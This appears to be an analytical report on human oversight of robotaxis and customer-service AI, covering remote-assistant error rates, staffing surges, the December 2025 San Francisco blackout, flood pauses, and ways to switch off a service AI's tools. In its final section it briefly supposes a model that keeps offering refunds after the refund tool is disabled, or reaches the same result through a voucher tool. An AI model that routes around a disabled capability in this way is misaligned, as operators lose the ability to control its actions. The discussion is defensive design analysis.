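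A service worker can usually take a minute to read the chat but may still make little effort, as the angry customers on Taobao found.

### Fatigue and workload

Folkard and Tucker's *Shift Work, Safety and Productivity* (2003) pooled studies of industrial accidents and injuries. The risk was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts, and 36% higher on the fourth night in a row than on the first. These studies covered industrial injuries rather than errors in screen work, but the pattern is a reason to look closely at Aurora's runs of 12-hour night shifts.

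Aurora trains its staff about fatigue, lets them take time off for it and forbids retaliation against anyone who reports it, according to the letters that open with Interiano. May Mobility asks its assistants before every shift whether they are well rested, but self-reports are a weak safeguard. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) restricted people to six hours in bed a night for two weeks, and their attention kept deteriorating while they reported feeling only slightly sleepy. May Mobility sensibly also has a manager assess each assistant.

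Too much work causes a different kind of error. An assistant with a timer on the screen and more requests waiting will look at less of the video, and a worker with 80 refunds to approve before lunch will read fewer of the policies. A company that rewards speed without measuring accuracy is likely to get faster answers that are more often wrong.

### What a second check adds

Companies often defend human error rates by pointing out that the vehicle also checks the answer. If human assistants answer 10,000 requests and get 1% wrong, they make 100 errors. If the vehicle catches 90% of those, 10 remain.

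The calculation assumes that the vehicle is as likely to catch one human error as another. Low sun on the bus's lights could mislead the assistant and the car alike, since both depend on the same cameras. If s is the share of the person's errors to which the vehicle is also blind, and it catches 90% of the rest, the number left is

100 × [s + 0.1 × (1 − s)].

| Share of errors in a common blind spot | Errors the vehicle catches | Errors left |
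| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 | 10 |
| 10% | 81 | 19 |
| 40% | 54 | 46 |
| All | 0 | 100 |

Even a modest overlap matters more than the quality of the check. With a 40% overlap, a perfect check on the other errors would still leave 40 of every 100 errors uncaught.

The overlap is probably large for the questions that matter most, because a car requests help with things it can't determine itself. A company will overstate its safety if it measures its human check only on suggested paths, which the car's sensors can test, and quotes the result for every kind of request.

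A good second check uses different evidence from the first. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have used the online apps that track school buses to keep its cars away from them. School Bus Fleet describes a HAAS Alert product that lets a stopped bus send a warning to approaching vehicles. Neither depends on seeing the bus's lights, so a car could reject a "No" about a bus that was reporting a stop. For refunds, the equivalent is checking the payment record instead of rereading the same chat.

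### Which remedies are worth having

The easiest remedy would be for Waymo to split the Austin question into three: is this a school bus, are red lights flashing, and is a stop arm out? The assistant should be able to answer "can't tell" to each, and the car should stay where it is unless the answers make it clear that it may move. This would help if the assistant had misread the question, but not if they had failed to see the stop arms.

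A worker handling refunds can decide before seeing what the AI proposes. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think*. People using them followed wrong AI suggestions less often than people who got a suggestion with an explanation, but they also liked these designs least. An airline could use such designs only for large or unusual refunds, where a worker's independent opinion is worth the extra time.

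Longer video is worth having when the vehicle has already stopped. Ten more seconds would have shown many flashes of the bus's lights, and the delay would hardly have mattered because the car was empty. But the assistant would also have seen four drivers ignore the bus, which might have made stopping seem unnecessary.

A second assistant gives less protection when the same thing can mislead both. If two assistants each made independent errors on 1% of requests, both would be wrong on 1 request in 10,000. If a quarter of each assistant's errors came from something that would mislead anybody, such as glare on the lens, both would be wrong on about 26 in 10,000. People who work together may also fail to act as two separate checks. When Skitka and colleagues repeated their flight experiment with two-person crews in 2000, the crews made about as many errors as individuals did. The second assistant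 therefore shouldn't see the first one's answer. Asking two people every time would double the work, so it makes most sense for answers that let a car do something dangerous.

Planting test cases in a reviewer's normal work has better evidence behind it than most remedies. Airports add images of fake weapons to luggage scans, which keeps targets from becoming too rare and shows which screeners miss them. Waymo could mix recorded scenes with known answers into a remote assistant's ordinary requests, and an airline could plant incorrect refunds that are blocked from being paid. The reviewer should be told immediately whether they got the test case right.

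Such tests measure common errors much better than rare ones. An assistant who gets 300 test cases right in a row probably has an error rate below 1%, since someone with a 1% rate would do that only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 5,000 would take about 15,000 cases without an error. A company could reach that number only by pooling results from many people.

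Breaks help people who watch continuously. In Mackworth's experiments, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance. May Mobility's breaks are much shorter, but its assistants don't have to stare at a blank dial as Mackworth's subjects did. Breaks would help safety drivers and chat supervisors more.

For school buses, a fixed rule is probably better than any of these. Once a car has stopped for a bus, it could stay there until the bus drives off or folds in its stop arms, whatever a single assistant says. Sometimes the bus would just have broken lights or a driver on a break, and the wait would delay a passenger by a few minutes. On East Oltorf Street, the Waymo had no passenger, and the drivers behind it were legally required to wait too.

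## How many staff are needed, and what happens when requests surge

Remote assistants, however accurate, can help a car only if it can reach them. On an ordinary day, a few dozen people can handle requests from several thousand robotaxis, but this becomes difficult when one event causes hundreds of cars to request help at the same time.

### How many vehicles each assistant covers

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for its 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The 70 include the American team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 were answering ordinary questions. The fleet has since grown to 3,500 in June, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026), and 4,488 in November, according to Rivers. Waymo doesn't seem to have published a newer staff count. With the same 70 people, each would now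 cover 64 vehicles, though the company has probably hired more.

Other published ratios are hard to compare with Waymo's. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. Wong, in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of six vehicles per remote worker today, rising to 26 by 2035. Goldman may be counting everyone on the payroll, while Waymo counts only people on duty, which could explain why Waymo appears to have passed the 2035 forecast already. Filling one seat for all 168 hours of a week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so Waymo's 70 seats imply about 300 employees, or ten vehicles per employee.

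Waymo's ratio of staff to cars rules out the theory that people are secretly driving the cars, since 70 people can't steer a thousand cars at once. It is weaker evidence of how much help the cars need, though Human Progress argues that it proves they handle the vast majority of situations alone.

One reason is that many of the 3,000 vehicles are parked or charging at any given time. Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles a week, or about 190 miles a day per vehicle, which takes nearly 13 hours at an average of 15 mph, including stops. So a little over half the fleet was probably driving at a typical moment, with about 23 moving cars per assistant, and more at rush hour.

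The more important missing number is how often cars request help. All seven companies that answered Senator Edward J. Markey refused to disclose it, according to his office. California's filings give a rough minimum. At the 4.9 remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles that Hubbard found in them, four million miles a week would produce about 19,600 stops, or two a minute. Seventy assistants could then spend 36 minutes on each. Either most requests never show up as stops, or Waymo keeps far more people on duty than it ordinarily needs, and probably both are true.

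### How a backlog forms

The number of assistants a fleet keeps busy equals the requests arriving per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. The example below uses invented numbers for both because Waymo publishes neither.

Suppose 2,000 vehicles are on the road, each requests help once an hour, and each answer takes one minute. About 33 requests arrive every minute and keep 33 of the 70 assistants busy. If the requests are independent, the number per minute typically varies by only about 6, the square root of the average. A minute with 50 requests would be rare, and one with more than 70 would practically never happen.

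Suppose the traffic lights fail in one city, and 829 of the vehicles each start requesting help every ten minutes. Those vehicles send about 83 requests a minute and the other 1,171 still send about 20, for a total of about 102. The assistants can answer only 70 a minute, so at first the queue grows by about 32 vehicles a minute.

If every car stops until it gets an answer, the queue levels off after roughly half an hour, because cars waiting at one intersection don't reach the next one and so send no new requests. By then, each car waits about five minutes, and about 410 cars are standing still. Some 300 of them are in the city with the failed lights, more than a third of the cars there.

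The other 100 or so are in cities where nothing has happened. A car in Phoenix that needs help with a parked truck waits the same five minutes, unless the system puts it ahead of the rest. Sharing one pool of assistants across cities uses their time well on ordinary days, but it also lets a local problem slow down the whole fleet.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, then waits for the answer.

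Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger service:

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Noon | The first lights failed. Waymo's cars crossed the intersections without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceeded the usual number, and answers slowed down |
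| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or bring them back |
| The next day | Service resumed, except where the power was still out |

The filing doesn't explain why five fairly calm hours ended so suddenly. The sun set shortly before 5 p.m. that day, and a dead traffic light may be harder for a car to recognize in the dark, but that is a guess. Evening traffic could also have contributed.

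Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area, where they had 1,593 "stoppage events". The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* defines these as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle can't proceed without outside help, for example from a remote assistant. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, Waymo had to send people to retrieve the car.

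Waymo says the total overstates its effect on traffic. Some of the cars had stopped because of congestion or another driver's erratic behavior, and others were in ordinary situations such as a crowded merge. The company adds that nobody can be certain a car needed help without an expert review of each stop. These are fair objections, but the definition also excludes a car that blocks an intersection for 110 seconds, and it counts an hour-long blockage only once, the same as a two-minute stop.

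The 829 robotaxis stalled over 1,500 times, an average of about two stops each. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, incorrectly describes the total as the number of robotaxis that stalled.

Most of the driving went well. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement in techyes' *Waymo explains Saturday's self-driving shutdown in San Francisco*. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of those crossings would have had no long stop. The main problem was a shortage of people to answer the remaining requests.

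### What the city experienced

SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire that started the disruption. Police or firefighters moved two of the cars. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, acknowledged in its own filing that the city's records are incomplete.

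Waymo was also slow to answer the phone, and in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The power cut had therefore overloaded both the staff who respond to the cars and the staff who take the city's calls at the same time. The phone delay was arguably the worse failure, because a dispatcher with a fire engine stuck behind a robotaxi has the most urgent request.

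Koopman told Fortune that this was a failure of operational management and that Waymo should have stopped the service earlier. The timeline supports him, since Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after the surge. In the invented example, the backlog reached nearly its full size in about half that time. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, argued that it was possible to plan for such an event. "California loses power all the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

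Waymo was slow to release the figures. At a CPUC conference on January 9, it treated the number of stops as confidential, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It published the number three weeks later. At a city hearing on March 2, it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. It also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles, although it had published the number of each two weeks earlier. According to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, Waymo has since claimed confidentiality for parts of its report on April to June 2026.

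### Reducing the questions instead of adding people

Waymo's main fix was to reduce how often its cars request help. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which tells every car there to expect dark traffic signals. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, as saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, gave its emergency hotline staff more training, and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

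This is probably better than hiring for the worst day. Ending the backlog in the example with staff alone would take about 30 more assistants, who would have little to do the rest of the year. The original 70 could keep up if the cars in the blackout requested help every twenty minutes instead of every ten. They could also keep up if they handled each request in 40 seconds instead of 60, for instance because one answer covered every car waiting at the same intersection.

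The drawback is that the cars lose a human check in the conditions where they used to request one. Whether that matters depends on how often assistants told a car to wait. If they approved almost every crossing, the check did little except delay traffic, but if they refused one in fifty, Waymo has removed a check that was preventing accidents. The company must have these figures, and they would be more useful to the public than the number of stops.

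The blackout setting also solves only the problem of dark signals. A large earthquake would cut the power, but it would also put rubble in the streets and might knock out the mobile network that carries the requests. Koopman suggested in Axios that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. Such drills could reveal what else would make many cars request help at once.

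### The Fourth of July and other shared causes

Waymo's next big problem in San Francisco was on July 4, 2026, when more people than the city expected came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. Afterward, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of battery, and tow trucks had to remove them. There were no reports of injuries.

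More than 30 of the cars got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). The mayor wrote to the state that the cars had struggled with the crowds even before the fireworks began and had later trapped public shuttles in the gridlock. Waymo said it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup games.

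It is unclear how much of the jam was Waymo's fault. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes a line of stalled Waymos blocking a key connecting road and reports that by 9 p.m., two-thirds of Uber's drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less. Uber, a competitor, used that figure to blame Waymo. But the number of private cars would have slowed everyone down, and the president of the city's Board of Supervisors called the stalled Waymos one part of a "stew of bad things".

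None of these accounts mentions a shortage of remote assistants, and having more assistants might not have helped much. An assistant in Arizona can suggest a way around a blocked road if there is one, but can't recharge a battery. Waymo needed tow trucks and people on foot that night, and the traffic its cars were stuck in would have delayed that help too. The company hasn't said how many of its cars ran out of power.

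China has had similar events. On March 31, 2026, nearly 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stalled in Wuhan, in what Caixin Global's *Chinese robotaxi firms race to cut costs* (2026) calls a major operational failure. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, cars belonging to Pony.ai, another robotaxi company, pulled over by themselves, as they should, but a remote worker whom Wong interviewed still spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers inside. In May 2026, pop concerts in Guangzhou filled Pony.ai's cars with first-time riders, many of whom pressed the service button to ask where to put their luggage.

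In each case, one cause affected many cars at once, so their requests were no longer independent. The example assumed they were, which is why 70 assistants looked so safe. Human drivers also get stuck in blackouts and crowds, but they react differently from one another, and a few bold ones will usually get through. Cars that run the same software are likely to hesitate at the same thing. When the first Waymo in a line doesn't know what to do, the rest "turn into paperweights", the head of San Francisco's firefighters' union told KQED.

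Better software makes the average day easier but doesn't necessarily shrink these surges. Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, expects no significant rise in the ratio of staff to vehicles as the fleet grows, according to KrASIA's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving*. That may well be right for ordinary days, but to prepare for surges, a company has to estimate how many cars a single event could stop and whether each would need an answer, a phone call or a tow.

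### When a storm cancels sixty flights

Airlines have dealt with surges like this for decades, sometimes badly. Over Christmas 2022, Southwest Airlines canceled about 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers. The US Department of Transportation later imposed a $140 million penalty, partly because the airline had failed to give them adequate help.

Suppose a storm cancels 60 flights with 150 passengers each, and the airline's service AI can rebook 70% of the 9,000 people. The other 2,700 need a service worker, perhaps because they use a wheelchair or have a connecting flight on another airline. If 50 workers are available and each case takes ten minutes, they can handle 300 cases an hour. The table shows how long the last passenger waits under different arrangements.

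| What the airline does | Time until the last case is settled |
| --- | --- |
| Relies on its 50 workers | 9 hours |
| Offers callbacks | 9 hours, but nobody has to stay on the line |
| Brings in 30 reserve workers after two hours | About 6½ hours |
| Changes its systems so that half as many passengers need a worker | 4½ hours |
| Does this and brings in the reserves | About 3½ hours |

A callback system adds no capacity, because the same staff still handle the same cases. It mainly lets passengers sleep or eat while they wait, and lets the airline call the most urgent cases first. But seats keep selling during the wait, so a passenger called back after eight hours may find that tomorrow's flights are full. The airline can prevent some of this by reserving a seat for each passenger when they join the queue.

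Callbacks can also reduce duplicate requests. A car that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests, but a waiting passenger may redial, open a chat and then send an email. If each of the 2,700 tries again once, workers face 5,400 contacts and have to work out that half are duplicates. A believable promise to call back at a stated time gives passengers less reason to try again. The airline should also link all of a passenger's messages to one booking, so that settling the case closes them all.

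Reserve workers add capacity only if they already know the job. Pony.ai gives new remote staff about a month of training, followed by around six months under an experienced colleague, so a company needs to train its reserves well before a storm. An airline can keep some in reserve by paying trained workers to be on call, or by having managers and back-office staff take a few customer cases every month. Reserves who live nearby may be stuck in the same storm, so it helps to have some in another city or working from home.

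The biggest saving in the table comes from settling more cases without a worker, much as Waymo's blackout setting does for cars. The airline could automatically rebook families together or send everyone a hotel voucher before they ask. A mistake in such a rule would affect thousands of people at once, so a worker should check a few dozen of the new bookings before the software makes the rest.

A failure of the service AI can itself cause a surge. If the AI handles 80% of the airline's conversations and stops working, staff face five times their usual number, even in perfect weather. At Klarna's share of two-thirds, they would face three times as many. The surge gets worse as the AI improves, because the airline will probably have cut its staff to match. A cheap backup is a web form that doesn't use the AI. Passengers can enter their booking number and when they are due to fly, and the form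 can offer a time for a callback.

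## How a vehicle or a whole service is stopped when help is not enough

A callback form keeps a service going while staff catch up, but sometimes it is better to stop one car, one refund tool or every robotaxi in a city. Stopping is usually the cautious choice, but a car can hurt someone if it stops in the wrong place, and a fleet that stops too late can block streets it should already have left.

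### Choosing where to stop

A car that can't continue its trip has three main options:

| Where it stops | What has to keep working | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In its lane | The brakes | Another car hits it from behind, or it blocks the road |
| At the curb or on the shoulder | Brakes, steering and a view to the side | It hits somebody on the way there |
| Off the road, such as at the next exit | Nearly everything, for a minute or more | The fault gets worse before it arrives |

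At 65 mph, a car braking hard takes about four seconds to stop. Crossing two lanes to reach the shoulder may take fifteen, and an exit a mile ahead is 55 seconds away. A car that has lost one of several cameras can probably reach the exit. If its main computer is failing, it should stop while it still can, even in a traffic lane.

Stopping in a lane doesn't automatically count as reaching a minimal risk condition. Brettin and colleagues point out that J3016, the standard that defines the levels of automation, gives such a stop as an example of "failure mitigation". The standard treats this cruder backup separately and leaves it outside its scope.

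How hard the car brakes also matters. Suppose it is driving at 30 mph and the driver behind, at the same speed, needs 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake hard, at 7 m/s², the second must be at least 20 m behind to avoid a collision. If the first car brakes gently, at 3 m/s², and the second still brakes hard, a gap of 6 m is enough. A car with a minor fault should therefore slow down gently, and brake hard only when something is in front of it.

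### When the data link drops

A robotaxi that loses its connection on roads it was designed for can keep driving to a good place to stop, or finish the trip if it can handle everything it encounters. But a remotely driven car that loses its connection needs an automatic way to stop at once.

A lost connection can also affect many cars at once. In August 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped in the travel lanes of San Francisco's North Beach, a neighborhood of narrow streets, and couldn't clear the road. *When Stopping Fails* lists this as a control failure. Cruise, the General Motors-owned company the cars belonged to, blamed a music festival for overloading the mobile network. Stopping may be a reasonable response for one car that can't reach its remote staff, but ten cars stopping within a few blocks closed the neighborhood's streets. Storing a map of suitable curb spaces in each car would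 help, because the car could use it to find a place to pull over without a connection.

### How a stopped car does harm

*When Stopping Fails* collects eleven publicly documented incidents involving driverless vehicles. In seven of them, a vehicle got in other people's way by stopping or hesitating. In one, a food-delivery robot held up a fire truck. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as designed, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. A police officer had to step in, and the stopped cars made it harder for drivers to see ahead.

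The eleven incidents were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how often stopping is the wrong decision. Uneventful stops, such as a car with a faulty sensor parking at the curb, go unreported. The incidents do show that a stop can keep the car and its passenger safe while putting others at risk, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance stuck behind the car.

The paper proposes cars that can understand gestures and spoken instructions from people at the scene. That would have helped in Austin, where an officer could have told the cars to move up. But people could easily misuse a car that obeys anyone who sounds official, so the cars also need a way to tell an officer from a prankster.

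### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The worst known case happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, when a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over is normally the right response to a minor collision because it clears the lane. The software had classified the impact as a side collision, which made moving seem reasonable. According to an engineering review by the consultancy Exponent, commissioned by Cruise, one of the car's side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. A remote assistant who saw this would probably have told the car to stay where it was, but the car moved before anyone looked.

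*When Stopping Fails* attributes the added harm to a sudden stop, which seems to be a misreading. The lesson is instead that after a collision that might involve a person, the car should stay still until someone has checked around it, even if it blocks a lane for a minute. Cruise changed its software along these lines when it recalled 950 cars in November 2023.

Cruise estimated in its recall report that, without the change, a similar crash might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles a week in February 2026. At that mileage, a flaw like Cruise's would cause such a crash once every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

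California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. The DMV said this was partly because Cruise had not shown it the footage of a Cruise car dragging a pedestrian. Cruise disputed that, but took its driverless cars off the road nationwide two days later. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### What police and firefighters can do on the spot

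An officer who finds a robotaxi in the way can reach the company's staff through the car or by calling the company's emergency line. Waymo's cars have a steering wheel and pedals, so the officer can also drive one away once it has left automated mode, as happened after the shooting in Austin. Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi has neither, so remote staff have to get it moving or a truck has to tow it.

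All of these take time that emergency crews may not have. *When Stopping Fails* cites complaints from San Francisco's transport agency that crews must follow a complicated procedure to take manual control of a car. During the power cut of December 2025, emergency staff waited up to 53 minutes on Waymo's phone line. A physical switch that puts the car in neutral would be faster, but thieves and vandals could use it too.

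Pulling over a driverless car can also be awkward. In 2022, San Francisco police stopped one that was driving at night without headlights. When the officer walked away, it moved forward a little, then stopped again and put on its hazard lights. The car may only have been moving to a better place to stop, but the officer would have found it hard to distinguish this from driving off.

Since July 2026, California's emergency officials have also been able to mark an area as off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it. This keeps more cars from arriving at a fire but does little about a car that is already stuck there.

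### Deciding to stop a fleet

When the same problem threatens hundreds of cars, the company can take some of them off the road, reroute the rest or suspend the service. It can also recall the cars, which for robotaxis usually means a software update rather than a trip to a garage.

Waymo's staff follow forecasts and official warnings, and its Field Safety Committee reviews incidents such as the construction-zone entries in April. Its four main weather pauses in the past year came at different points in the trouble:

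| Date | What prompted the pause | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | A flash flood warning | San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 2026 | An empty car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta, and forecasters expected storms in Texas | Five cities |
| November 18, 2026 | Streets were flooding and cars had stalled | Bay Area |
| November 23, 2026 | A forecast of storms and very high tides | Bay Area |

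The details of the first two come from KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*, TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* and Quartz (2026).

The Atlanta case shows the risk of relying on forecasts. The car drove onto the flooded road on May 20, a month after Waymo finished tightening its weather limits to keep cars away from floodwater. These limits work only if the forecast is right about each neighborhood, and a blocked drain can flood a single street in a few minutes.

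### The flood of November 18

Heavy rain hit the Bay Area on the morning of Wednesday, November 18, 2026. According to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026), Waymo said it had been tracking the storm for hours and had scaled back its operations before stopping them. The accounts give no figure for the reduction.

Several Waymo cars stalled on San Francisco's flooded streets. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes one that stopped at about 10:20 a.m. in front of water spouting from a manhole. It blocked one of the few passable lanes, which the woman who filmed it called the shallowest. The San Francisco Chronicle, as quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), reported that other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get past.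 Waymo notified riders of the service pause through its app shortly after 11 a.m.

The Waymo on Oak Street may have been right to stop. About fifteen minutes later, firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater elsewhere in the city, so human drivers were making the mistake of driving on. The problem was where the Waymo stopped and that it stayed there.

Remote help was slow. One rider, Amy Gutierrez, told the Chronicle that her car stopped at an intersection on Fell Street and that company support passed her to three specialists, who needed half an hour of false starts to get the car into the right lane. If every stuck car took three people for half an hour, the 70 assistants Waymo had on duty in February could free at most about 47 cars an hour, with no one left to help the rest of the fleet. Another rider, Edward Frazer, wrote that his car had pulled over more than ten times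 in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support.

Shrinking the fleet reduces the number of cars that get stuck, but each remaining car is just as likely to get stuck. If 5% of cars stall, a fleet of 400 will have 20 stalled cars and a fleet of 200 will have ten, still enough to block several important streets. Keeping the remaining cars out of low-lying areas helps more. The company could also close a street to the whole fleet as soon as one car stalls there. More than one Waymo apparently got stuck on Oak Street that morning.

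Frazer's trip had begun shortly before 9 a.m., two hours before the pause. Counting unplanned stops would probably have raised the alarm earlier. Suppose 300 cars in a city each cover ten miles an hour and normally make one unplanned stop every 200 miles, about the rate of remote assistance stops in California's filings. The company would expect two or three stops in any ten minutes, and would see ten or more by chance only about once every 25 days. If 30 of the cars reached flooded streets and each stopped every nine minutes, as Frazer's did, the tenth stop would come in about three minutes.

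An alarm like this is only useful if somebody has the authority to act on it. The person watching the count has to decide while most of the cars are still running normally and a pause looks least necessary, because a fleet takes time to leave the streets. Waymo can refuse new rides immediately, but cars with passengers have to finish their trips or find somewhere dry to let people out, and the empty ones have to drive home through the same water.

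### The pause before the next storm

Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service ahead of the next storm. The suspension began at 4 a.m. on Monday, November 23, and the company cited "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories". ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the storm was due on Tuesday and that the king tides, the highest of the year, would peak on Tuesday and Wednesday.

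San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, thanked Waymo for its decision to pause service. In the same message, he advised people to run errands and do their holiday travel on Monday, so Waymo's cars were parked on the day he thought best for getting around. Some of Waymo's usual riders presumably drove themselves instead. High tides alone could flood some streets on Monday, which was a reason to start early, but a pause from Monday evening might have prevented nearly as much trouble.

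Lurie said the pause would go on indefinitely (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). After the earlier flood, Waymo had told riders it would return once the roads improved and the forecast was clear, and its staff consulted the city's emergency managers about when that would be.

### California's freeway restriction

Waymo itself decided to pause for floods, but the state intervened on freeways after the company's fixes had failed. When Waymo first paused freeway rides in May, it told Quartz that it was adding "recent technical learnings" to its software and expected to resume soon. The construction-zone incidents started again about two months after its cars returned.

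Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the two incidents that led to the DMV's order. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo. The company said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated".

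The DMV disagreed, citing "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment despite restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incidents on May 18, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Its order took effect on November 11 and became public six days later. It covers both of Waymo's permits for driverless cars, one for carrying the public and one for testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo's own, wider pause also covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

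Both the restriction and the wider pause were still in effect in mid-November, according to the latest reports. Waymo must first show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV has set no timetable.

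### Whether the cars on the freeway asked for help

None of the published accounts mentions a request for help from any of the cars that entered the closures, and there probably wasn't one. A car that hasn't recognized a construction zone has no reason to request help. A car that detected the cones but gave priority to avoiding other hazards, the second cause in Waymo's June recall, would have requested help only if its software treated the cones as a reason to do so. In either case, even excellent remote staff might have made no difference.

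A self-driving car approaching a closed freeway lane may have time to ask for help. American guidance for road works puts the first warning sign almost a mile before the cones begin to close the lane. At 65 mph, a car that detects the sign has 54 seconds, plenty for a remote assistant to look at the sign and tell it to move over. If the car detects the closure only at the cones, it has about eight seconds, because they close a 12-foot lane over roughly 780 feet. It should then change lanes or slow down by itself.

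A defense that doesn't depend on the car detecting anything would be better. California's road agency publishes planned lane closures, so Waymo could keep its cars out of those stretches at the listed times. This wouldn't cover emergency closures or late changes. If one car drives into a closure by mistake, remote staff or software comparing its path with the closure list could warn the cars behind it. Such a warning might have stopped the second and third cars on Route 101.

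### How much evidence should end a pause

The eleven closed-lane incidents that Rivers counted in October and early November were about 3.6 days apart on average. At that rate, eleven days of full service would pass without an incident only about 5% of the time, so such a stretch would be fairly good evidence that a new fix had helped.

But Waymo can't run at full service while the restriction lasts. It is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, and if those cars drive a twentieth of the old mileage, gathering the same evidence would take about 220 days. Showing that incidents had become ten times rarer would take ten times as long as that.

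The company can speed this up by driving past closures on purpose, replaying recordings of earlier incidents and building mock work zones on a closed track, instead of waiting to encounter closures in ordinary traffic. But Waymo chooses these tests, so its software may do well on every layout the engineers thought of and fail on the next one. The DMV could reasonably allow a few cars back at night or on one freeway first, then expand the service if the count stays at zero.

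### Switching off part of a service AI

Operators can stop a customer-service AI in smaller steps than a robotaxi fleet. Suppose an airline finds that its AI has been paying some refunds twice.

| What the airline switches off | What still works | What the staff take on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment of refunds above $100 | Everything else, including small refunds | A few large cases |
| The refund tool | Seat changes, rebooking, questions | Every refund |
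| The whole subject of refunds | Other subjects | Every refund and every question about one |
| The AI | The web form | Everything |

The quickest way to switch off a tool is to set the ordinary software that carries out the model's requests to reject any request for that tool. This takes effect even in conversations already under way, including those where the model has promised a refund. The airline should then remove the tool from the model's list and tell the model what to say to customers. Otherwise the model may keep offering refunds that fail, or try to reach the same result with another tool, such as one that issues vouchers.

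Stopping the AI from handling one subject is harder because the airline has to detect which messages are about it. A passenger who asks "will I get anything back?" is asking about a refund without using the word. During the pause, the airline can run sorting software on every message and accept that the software will send some passengers to a worker unnecessarily.

None of this repairs the earlier mistakes. The airline still has to find the double payments and any passengers who got a wrong answer, and it has to decide what to do with refunds that were waiting for approval when the tool was shut off. Holding those refunds is safer than canceling them, as long as someone is responsible for keeping track of them.

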